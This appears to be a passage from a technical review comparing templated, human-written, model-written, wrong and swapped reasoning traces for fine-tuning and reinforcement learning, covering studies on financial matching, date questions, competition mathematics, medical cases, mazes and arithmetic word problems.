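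The Qwen model already tended to check its results and to backtrack (drop an approach that wasn't working). The Llama model rarely did either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote traces that showed both behaviours, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Fine-tuning the Llama model on backtracking traces before reinforcement learning brought it up to the Qwen model's level.

Traces that showed the behaviours but reached wrong solutions worked as well as traces with correct solutions. Empty traces, and meaningless filler as long as the real traces, left the Llama model at about 30% to 35%, so extra tokens didn't cause the improvement.

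The two models probably lacked different things, which may explain the apparent conflict with the GSM8K result, where traces with almost no content doubled the score. OLMo needed a format that the grader could read, while Llama needed to try several combinations and detect when one failed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what already appears in some successful attempts, so the most useful traces are probably those that supply what the model lacks.

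This is a reason to include a checking step in a template, but only if the check can find an error. In the number-matching task, a useful check might be to reread the column heading before giving the verdict. A fixed sentence such as "I have checked the result" would add the words without a check. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also warns that training can make a behaviour more common even if it isn't associated with correct answers, and recommends testing for that association before rewarding the behaviour.

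### When a model stops using its own steps

Final scores don't show whether a model still uses the steps it writes. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tracked this during training, using very small models and traces with one intermediate step. A typical example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96.

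They trained the models from scratch on two million such examples, with errors in some of them. In one experiment, they replaced a number in 1% of the questions and in 10% of the middle steps, but kept the original answers. The model then went through four phases:

1. It learned the format within about 1,000 training steps, putting operators and arrows in the right places.
2. It worked out the answer from the middle step. Accuracy reached about 90%, because one middle step in ten was wrong.
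3. It used both the question and the middle step. When they disagreed, it spread its guess almost evenly over all 97 numbers.
4. It worked out the answer from the question and ignored the middle step. Accuracy rose to about 99%.

The fourth phase gave the best score, although by then the written middle step no longer affected the answer. The researchers found this by replacing that step with a random one and checking whether the answer changed.

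With clean data, the models kept using the middle step, even though skipping it would have given the same loss. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since getting the answer from the middle step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. When they made the question harder, the middle step had to contain more errors before the models stopped using it. A template slot that completes a substantial part of the reasoning may therefore stay in use at higher error rates than one that mostly repeats the question.

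The kind of error matters too. In Pang and colleagues' damaged data, GPT-4.1 reversed both the reasoning and the answer, so the trace still predicted the answer and training did not encourage the model to ignore it. Bhambri and colleagues paired wrong traces with right answers, which does encourage a model to ignore the trace. Their models may have still answered many questions correctly by doing so.

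The models were tiny and had no earlier training, and the timing of the phases varied between random starts. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning. Still, their results suggest that longer fine-tuning on imperfect traces could raise accuracy while making the traces less faithful.

The models also relied less on the middle step when a question offered a shortcut to the answer. In another version of the task, the last operation was a multiplication, so when the question included multiplication by zero, the answer was zero whatever the middle step contained. Number pairs with different digits, such as the BHP near miss, offer a similar shortcut.

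## Templated traces compared with human-written and model-written ones

A developer can get training traces from people, from the free-form output of a reasoning model, or from a template. Pang and colleagues compared all three on their two financial tasks. For the templated traces, they used PARO, in which Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking follows an expert outline. The free-form traces were the reasoning text that the same model generates before its reply. They trained each student, a Qwen3-8B model, on one set of traces and then with reinforcement learning.

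| Task | Training traces | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number matching | 1,000 human | 91.8 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| Number matching | 10,000 human | 92.3 | 87.1 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| Number matching | 1,000 free-form | 90.4 | 83.1 | 76.0 | 79.4 |
| Number matching | 1,000 templated | 92.2 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Bank transactions | 1,000 human | 87.9 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
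| Bank transactions | 1,000 free-form | 85.7 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Bank transactions | 1,000 templated | 88.2 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 87.9 |

Templated and human traces gave roughly equal results. On number matching, the student trained on templated traces found more of the true matches but raised more false alarms than the one trained on 10,000 human traces. This is still a good result for templates, because they took far less human work.

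The lead over free-form traces is larger, at 4.2 F1 points on number matching and 2.3 on transactions. Pang and colleagues attribute it to the verbosity and noise of raw reasoning. However, they limited outputs to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing, and a reasoning model's internal text can easily run longer, so some of these student models may have learned to write traces they could not finish within the limit.

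The templated traces also follow an outline and are short, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two properties. A fourth set, with brief explanations from the same model but no outline, would have separated them. The number-matching scores cover only annual reports, the kind of document in the training set. Human traces added less to reinforcement learning on prospectuses than on annual reports. The same may be true of templated traces, which Pang and colleagues did not test on prospectuses.

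### Free-form traces did better on questions about dates

Bhambri and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on CoTemp QA, the questions about which jobs or positions overlapped in time. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen students with about 1 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of trace:

- DeepSeek-R1's free-form traces, where these had reached the right answer
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini
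- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, from the question, the trace and the answer
- the two-sentence templated traces, which a program filled in

The DeepSeek-R1 traces produced the most accurate student in every case except Qwen3-8B. Students trained on the templated traces were the least accurate, behind even those trained on the summaries and explanations.

Training on templated traces also gave worse results here than training on answers alone. Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.3% with answers alone and 52.9% with templated traces. The gap was 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-1B and under a point for Llama-3.1-8B. On MARCO, the set of Bing queries, the same kind of template raised Qwen3-1.7B from 3.4% to 26.3% but made almost no difference to Llama-3.2-1B.

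The template's content is probably a large part of the problem, because it has no slot for comparing the dates. DeepSeek-R1 compares them employer by employer in its traces, and the summaries usually keep the result, such as which jobs covered the whole period. The experiment therefore compares complete free-form reasoning with a template that skips the central step, and a better template might have done much better.

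### What readers made of the traces

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people in the United States to rate the traces. Each person saw only one kind of trace, for the same five questions, along with the facts and the model's answer. The table gives some of the ratings, which are on a five-point scale. Higher is better in the first four rows and worse in the last three.

| Rating | DeepSeek-R1 | Summary | Explanation | Templated |
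|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow every step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers found the templated traces clearest and the DeepSeek-R1 traces hardest to follow, with statistically significant differences between the two on every measure. The summaries were almost as clear as the templated traces and took less effort to read.

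The templated traces scored 4.72 for having no major gaps, which is odd because they never compare the dates. Readers may have made the comparison themselves, which is easy with both date ranges in view. That would also explain the extra effort. Or they may have mistaken tidy text for complete reasoning. The study measured how clear the traces seemed, but didn't test whether readers could use them to catch a wrong answer.

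Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should treat training traces and explanations for users separately. The ratings for the summaries suggest that a developer could train on the long traces and show users a short summary, although the summary would be one step further than the trace from whatever the model computed.

### Distance from the student's own writing

One proposed explanation for the success of model-written traces is that they are closer to what the student would write itself. A developer can estimate how close they are from the student's loss on the traces before training. *Shape of Thought* reports a starting loss of 0.86 per token for human solutions to competition problems and 0.57 for a larger model's solutions. This means the student gave each token a typical probability of about 42% in the human solutions and 57% in the larger model's.

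Its main experiment compared training on human-written solutions, model-written solutions with right answers, and model-written solutions with wrong answers. The human solutions came with the public datasets. For the model-written ones, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each problem 64 times, then picked one attempt with the right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. They fine-tuned three smaller models on each source and tested them on competition mathematics (MATH-500), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

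| Test | Student | Human traces | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
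| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |

Training on model-written traces with wrong answers gave higher scores than training on correct human-written traces in seven of the nine rows. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B's results on the two mathematics tests, where it scored 53% and 69% before training and had little to gain.

Each figure is the best score at any point in training, which favors the less stable runs. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the average over training was 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human ones, so that row is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500, which averaged 16.2% with human traces, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces over five training runs.

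A trace with a wrong answer can still contain a good method. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses, and the task is to count the possible choices. One trace correctly split the problem into three cases (both mathematics courses, only algebra, only geometry) but miscounted two of them and got 15. Another trace reached the right answer, 9, by counting the same three combinations three times.

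Correct answers mattered more in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Student models scored 34% to 38% after training on successful attempts and 16% to 21% after training on failed ones. The dataset has no human solutions to compare with these attempts.

To test the distance explanation more directly, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions in its own words, keeping the same logical steps. This raised MATH-500 scores from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B reached only 34% with the larger model's own correct solutions.

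But the rewriting hardly changed the distance. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, fell from 4.00 to 3.87. In the published example, the rewritten solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the prompt specifies, which the human original lacks, so some of the gain may have come from the format.

Other results in the paper show that closeness isn't enough. The researchers had the larger model write deliberately nonsensical traces. Asked how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons, it multiplied by the square root of 24 and got 9.26 instead of 3. These traces had a starting loss of 0.59, about the same as that of the good ones, but Gemma-2-2B scored only 8% after training on them. It scored 18% when a quarter of the traces it trained on contained nonsense.

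Gemma-2-2B scored 15% after training on its own wrong-answer traces and 17% after training on human-written traces, even though a student's own writing should be the closest match to it. The students that Li, Xi and colleagues trained also did worse with the lower-loss traces. Closeness probably helps when the traces are otherwise about equally good, and matters less when one set contains much better reasoning.

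### Changing the reasoning but not the answer

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) took 5,000 examples of coding work by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and varied the reasoning while keeping the questions and answers fixed. Wang trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on Fable 5's own reasoning and another on replacement reasoning in the style of the Qwen family.

To write the replacements, Wang trained a generator on 10,000 conversations with a larger Qwen model. The generator learned to reconstruct the reasoning from the rest of the conversation, including the answer. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen reasoning from generated reasoning and picked the most convincing of four candidates.

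The student with Qwen-style reasoning solved 68.3% of problems on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, compared with 64.6% for the student with Fable 5's reasoning. On MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, it solved 59.5%, compared with 52.4%. The HumanEval+ gap is only six problems out of 164, and each figure comes from one training run. The Fable 5 student's score also swung between 66.5% and 33.5% during training. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the student with Qwen-style reasoning led at all five checkpoints.

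The replacement traces are answer-aware, which did serious harm in the mathematics experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues. It may have done less harm here because the generator learned from real reasoning, whereas their trace writer was instructed to argue for a known answer. But Wang acknowledges that the two traces for each answer could differ in much more than style.

A familiar style also did not make up for a weaker teacher. A third student trained on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the model whose style the generator had learned to copy. This student solved only 47.0% of HumanEval+ and 24.6% of MBPP+.

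Small students may have particular trouble with an imposed format. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that a 2-billion-parameter model struggled to learn with a template in the style of Mulberry, an earlier system for reasoning about images. They warn that expert traces can impose a layout that is hard for a small model to reproduce.

Their own method uses expert solutions as hints. The model first tries each problem alone. If every attempt fails, the next pass through the data reveals part of the reference solution, and the model writes a new solution that takes some content from the expert but uses its own wording and layout. If the new solution scores higher than all the unaided attempts, the model trains on it as a response to the original question, without the hint.

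This suggests a way to soften a template, but average distance may exaggerate how much softening it needs, since a student model soon learns the fixed sentences. Measuring distance only in the slots would be more useful.

### Twenty long traces for hard mathematics

Human-written traces did especially badly in an experiment on competition mathematics. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) took 50 problems from an online forum and collected solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and from volunteers who had once competed in mathematics. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested it on 256 recent competition problems.

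The volunteers' solutions went through four versions. The first was a detailed account of their thinking. The second had fixed headings, including "Let's restate the problem", "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach". The third added a section on simple special cases. The last put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people tend to write up a solution after finding it and state conclusions early.

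| Training traces | Number of traces | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 20 | 17.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.3 |
| Human, detailed account | 50 | 5.5 |
| Human, fixed headings | 50 | 5.0 |
| Human, with special cases | 50 | 3.9 |
| Human, in order of discovery | 50 | 4.5 |
| Last human version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8 or 10.0, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,499 to 4,953 | 11.1 to 12.4 |

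Training on 20 QwQ traces gave better results than training on any human version or any edit. Length can't explain this, because the human solutions averaged about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and the QwQ traces about 3,400 to 3,800. Correct answers don't explain it either, because a student trained on 50 QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers solved 21.2% of the problems.

Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' varied styles made their solutions hard to learn from, especially with so few examples. Two results fit this idea. Scores improved after a model edited the solutions, and a majority vote over 64 attempts raised the score for the first human version from 5.5% to 15.2%, because the student could often find the right answer but was very inconsistent.

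But the last row of the table suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the instruction-trained version of the student, so its writing should be both consistent and familiar. Yet after training on thousands of its traces, the student solved only about 12% of the problems. QwQ's traces probably also contained something the others lacked, such as real searching and recovery from mistakes. But versions of the student with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained little or nothing from QwQ's traces.

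The version with fixed headings resembles a template for an adaptive task. It requires a "But wait..." whether or not the solver hit an obstacle, and it gives no guidance on choosing the next method. It scored about the same as the version without headings.

### Reasoning from clinicians' case reports

Human reasoning gave better results in medicine. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports. A language model turned each report into a description of the patient, a numbered list of the clinicians' reasons, and the final diagnosis. Four physicians checked 100 cases and judged the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

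The lists are not continuous reasoning, so each student model first rewrote them as prose, with instructions to add nothing. Wu and colleagues had the students do the rewriting to keep a stronger model's knowledge out of the data. The content therefore came from clinicians and the wording from the student, much as in the rewriting experiment in *Shape of Thought*.

The table shows how often each student's first diagnosis was right, before and after fine-tuning. The tests were 897 held-out case reports and 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

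| Student | Case reports, before | Case reports, after | NEJM, before | NEJM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.1 | 27.8 | 7.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.4 | 24.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8 | 30.3 | 16.9 | 17.9 |

In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The untrained Llama model attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After training, it ruled out copper, the anti-rejection drug and other substances as causes, and gave the clinicians' diagnosis of schizophrenia.

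Wu and colleagues did not train any student on the same cases with the diagnoses alone, so the gains may not have come from the reasoning. The clinicians also knew the diagnosis when they wrote their reports, and in the dementia study by Su and colleagues, traces produced with the answer known did worse than labels alone. The same problem may affect Wu and colleagues' results, because Llama's accuracy on the case reports rose by 11.7 points while the share of the clinicians' reasons that appeared in its traces rose only from 45% to 49%.

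They also didn't compare the clinicians' reasoning with a model's reasoning on the same cases. The closest comparison is with MedReason-8B, a version of the same Llama model that had already been trained on model-written medical reasoning. Before training on any case reports, it scored 16.9% on the NEJM cases, the same as Llama after training on the clinicians' reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two training sets covered different questions, but it provides no evidence that clinicians are the better source.

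### What could reconcile the results

The difference between patterned and adaptive tasks explains some of the disagreement. An outline helps when it contains the method, as in number matching, but fixed headings can't supply a method for a new competition problem. This difference doesn't explain why templated traces did badly on CoTemp QA, which is also a patterned task.

The most likely reason is that the outline for number matching includes the comparison that decides the answer, while the CoTemp QA template leaves it out. Adding a slot to the CoTemp QA template for the two date ranges and whether they overlap would be a simple test of this explanation, but Bhambri and colleagues did not try it.

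The traces also differ in wording. A large Qwen model wrote the number-matching traces in its own words for a smaller Qwen student, while a program made the CoTemp QA traces by inserting facts into fixed sentences. If students learn better from traces that resemble their own writing, the number-matching traces have an advantage. Neither study varied the wording while keeping the steps the same.

The choice of student model may matter as much as the choice of task. DeepSeek-R1's traces were the best for every student except Qwen3-8B, which is also the only student Pang and colleagues used. Qwen3-8B had already learned to write long reasoning before either group trained it, so it may have had less to gain from free-form traces than the Llama models did.

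The studies also differed in whether reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Bhambri and colleagues stopped at fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues give scores for templated and free-form traces only after reinforcement learning, which in their other experiments nearly erased the effects of having fewer traces or wrong ones. Free-form traces might also have led on number matching before reinforcement learning, or the gap on CoTemp QA might have closed after it.

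## Right answers after wrong steps

Most of the scores so far count only final answers. Checking the slots of a templated trace as well can reveal right answers that follow wrong steps.

### Students trained on wrong traces

Bhambri and colleagues trained some student models on correct templated traces and others on traces with a wrong label and a wrong fact but the right answer. Both versions used the same template wording, so any difference between the students should come from the content of the slots.

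On the question about Haigazian University, a Llama student trained on the wrong version labeled the relation "overlap" and quoted the fact about the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959. It then gave the correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia".

The table gives the percentage of right answers after each kind of training. CoTemp QA contains the questions about overlapping jobs, MARCO contains the Bing queries, and bAbI contains the simple reading exercises.

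| Test | Student | Answers only | Right traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

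The first row is the most striking because wrong traces beat right ones by 11 points. But right traces did better in four of the seven rows, including the one with the largest student. Some gaps are also tiny. On bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B got only three more questions right out of 376 with wrong traces than with right ones. A cautious reading is that wrong content often does little harm, and that its effect depends on the task and the student.

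Training on wrong traces made the students' own traces worse. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B chose the right relation 47% of the time after training on right traces and 20% after training on wrong ones. The scores for the fact slot are harder to interpret, because a student that has seen only wrong facts there should rarely write the right one, yet Qwen3-1.7B did so 57% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 74%. On MARCO, students trained on wrong traces scored higher on this slot than those trained on right traces. Perhaps the scoring gives credit for partial overlap, or some of the "wrong" facts were relevant after all. Either way, the traces before the right answers may have been less wrong than intended.

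A student model trained on correct reasoning traces still produced faulty ones. It gave the right answer after a faulty trace on 72% of bAbI questions, and both the trace and the answer were fully correct on another 23%. Each question needs about three supporting facts, so a trace can easily miss one.

Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. They ran a chi-squared test on the two small students trained on wrong traces and got values of 0.34 and 2.93, both below the threshold of 3.84 for rejecting independence. But failing to reject independence doesn't prove it. If trace and answer accuracy were independent, values at least this large would occur in about 56% and 9% of samples, respectively, so the second result is fairly close to the threshold.

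The test may also have been too small to detect a connection reliably. If 95 of 950 traces were right, and right traces raised accuracy by ten points, a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time. These two students had also trained on data where the trace never supported the answer, so even if their answers were independent of their traces, we could conclude little about students trained on right traces.

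The paper's main figure, that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, also needs careful interpretation. It is the share of problems where both the trace and the answer were correct, so it falls whenever either correct traces or correct answers become less common, whether or not the two are connected.

The experiment shows that a student model can learn to give right answers after wrong traces. It cannot show whether the content of good reasoning matters, because even the correct CoTemp QA traces leave out the comparison of dates.

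### Search traces in mazes

A stricter test needs a task where the trace contains all the work. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The model receives the start, the goal and the walls, and must write a path.

The training traces come from A\* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. Each cell *n* has a score

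$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the steps left, in this case the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

Each operation becomes one line of the trace. For example, "create 5 7 c3 c10" adds the cell in column 5, row 7, which is 3 steps from the start and an estimated 10 from the goal. The trace is very repetitive because every line follows the same template: a verb, chosen from two, followed by four numbers.

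To check a trace, a program replays it line by line on its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace at the first line that is malformed, tries to enter a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or tries to close a cell that isn't open. It also rejects traces that never reach the goal or that lead to a different path from the model's answer. A path counts as right if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

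Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, on 500,000 mazes each. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search trace of an unrelated maze. One model learned from paths alone.

There were two kinds of training maze. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Random-wall mazes can have loops. The last column of the table shows how each model did on cave-like mazes, which none of them had trained on.

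| Training mazes | Training traces | Right paths, same kind of maze (%) | Valid traces among these (%) | Right paths, caves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | – | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 0 | 95.4 |

On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces gave about the same accuracy as training on correct ones, and both did far better than training without traces. On random-wall mazes, swapped traces did better than correct ones by 33 percentage points. The lead held in a second pair of runs with different starting weights, where accuracy was 86.8% with swapped traces and 64.9% with correct ones.

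The swapped traces clearly helped, but how they helped is less certain. They still contain general information about mazes, such as which cells are adjacent and how paths run. They also put thousands of tokens between the question and the answer, which might let the model do more computation before answering. A third set of traces, with meaningless filler of the same length, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

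Mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using either kind alone. With smaller training sets, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 65% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three-quarters. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model needs consistent traces more than correct ones. A model trained on a mixture may also fail to learn when to rely on its trace, whereas one trained only on swapped traces can learn to work out the path from the maze itself.

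### How closely validity and accuracy go together

In Valmeekam and colleagues' tables, right answers and valid traces are correlated for the models trained on correct traces. Across all five kinds of maze they tested, the Wilson model wrote a valid trace before about 96% of its right paths and about 2% of its wrong ones. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between right answers and valid traces.

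Part of this difference comes from the checker's rule that the trace must lead to the path in the answer, which 8% of all responses broke. Even if all those traces counted as valid, at most 16% of wrong paths would have had a valid trace. So a valid trace from this model was good evidence of a right path, but a right path was weaker evidence of a valid trace, particularly on long problems.

Another Wilson model was trained on 50,000 mazes whose correct traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It did much worse on mazes that needed longer traces.

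| Length of the correct trace (tokens) | Right paths (%) | Valid traces among these (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

The fall in validity looks smaller per step. A line takes about five tokens, so a trace of 3,750 tokens has about 750 lines. If each line independently had a 1 in 1,550 chance of containing a mistake, only about 62% of such traces would be valid. Many of the invalid traces could therefore be almost entirely right. An all-or-nothing check is appropriate for deciding whether a trace proves its answer, but it is a poor measure of how much of the trace was useful.

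After reinforcement learning, one of the two models trained on correct traces reached a larger share of its right answers after invalid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded both models only for right paths, regardless of what the traces contained. The Wilson model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its right paths that followed valid traces rose slightly, to 98.2%. The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right paths that followed valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

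Those percentages are shares of the right paths, which grew in number. As a share of all the test mazes, right paths after valid traces fell from 46% to 39%, while those after invalid traces rose from 11% to 50%. Almost all the improvement came with traces that a reader couldn't rely on. The swapped models also improved, reaching 99.5% on Wilson mazes, without ever writing a valid trace.

Reinforcement learning also made up for damaged traces in the word-problem experiments by Misra and colleagues. Even training on the worst set of traces led to a final accuracy only 1.8 points below that from training on clean solutions. Across all their models, accuracy before reinforcement learning barely correlated with accuracy after it.

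In an appendix to the maze study, Valmeekam and colleagues also report fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, which had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A\* traces written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct paths, including those on a third kind of maze with long corridors.

| Training | Wilson | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
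| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces still gave a huge improvement over the untrained model's 1.3% on Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone gave the same improvement, so the swapped traces added nothing there, and they did harm on caves. Correct traces added 21 points on long corridors, where every trace that came before a right path was valid. They also note that Qwen3-8B-Base may have seen maze problems before. Even so, this model is the most like those developers fine-tune in practice, and it did best with correct traces on two of the three kinds of maze.

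### Word problems with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a September 2026 study that shares some of its researchers with the maze study, moved the question to grade-school mathematics. Its problems come from iGSM, a generator that keeps a record of which quantities each calculation needs. One problem, slightly simplified, reads:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
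- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace defines one quantity at a time, starting with 18 ilea, 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands. It then adds the glands and ilea to get 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and multiplies the number of manatees by that result to get 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh.

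The checker confirms that the trace defines each quantity before using it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. It doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so a trace can pass and still give a wrong answer.

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the test problems up to 23. They used 4,096 test problems at each length in the table.

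| Operations needed | Right answers (%) | Right answers with an invalid trace (%) | Of these, traces that pass surface checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 78.1 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 51.2 |

Surface checks cover everything a reader could verify from the trace alone, such as the arithmetic and whether each symbol is defined. At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces, and 384 of those traces passed every surface check. Finding the errors in those 384 required comparing each trace with its problem.

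In one such trace, a quantity in the problem depends on the number of organs in an owl, but the model uses the number of cells instead. Both numbers happen to be 0, so the mistake doesn't affect the answer.

Coincidences like this explain most of the 384 cases. In 234 of them, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result with either input. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are more common in arithmetic modulo 23 than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and zero comes up often. The 31.6% rate therefore shouldn't be applied to other kinds of mathematics.

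Yes-or-no tasks could be worse, however. In the BHP near miss, for example, a wrong date still led to the right verdict.

Even on the longest problems, the model was much more likely to answer correctly when its trace was valid. At 23 operations, it was right in 94% of the cases with a valid trace and 32% of the cases with an invalid one, so a right answer no longer implied right steps.

### Where swapped traces stop working

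The same study repeated the swapping experiment with a model trained on traces from unrelated problems. It also trained models on traces in which the words and symbols of the opening sentences were in random order. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
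| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the scores on long problems in the last two rows are close to guessing. The model with swapped traces averaged 81.7%, lower than the model without traces. Both averages include many short problems, which a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps. Swapped traces gave no benefit here, unlike in the small maze models.

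The researchers suggest that the two tasks become hard in different ways. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size, but a longer word problem requires more calculations, each depending on the last. A model can do only so many dependent steps before it has to write something down, so the content of the trace should matter more as the number of steps grows. This would also explain why swapped traces did no harm on the shortest problems.

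A jumbled trace can fail the check and still be useful. With the first 10% jumbled, none of the model's traces was valid, because the checker couldn't parse the opening. But the opening still contained the names and values, and the rest of the trace was in order. The model was as accurate as one trained on correct traces at every length. With 30% jumbled, it still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model trained without traces.

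The study also tested a claim by Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, that models trained on it plan which quantities to compute. Their evidence was that the models solve problems in the fewest possible steps, but the training traces contained no unnecessary steps to imitate. When the study's researchers trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

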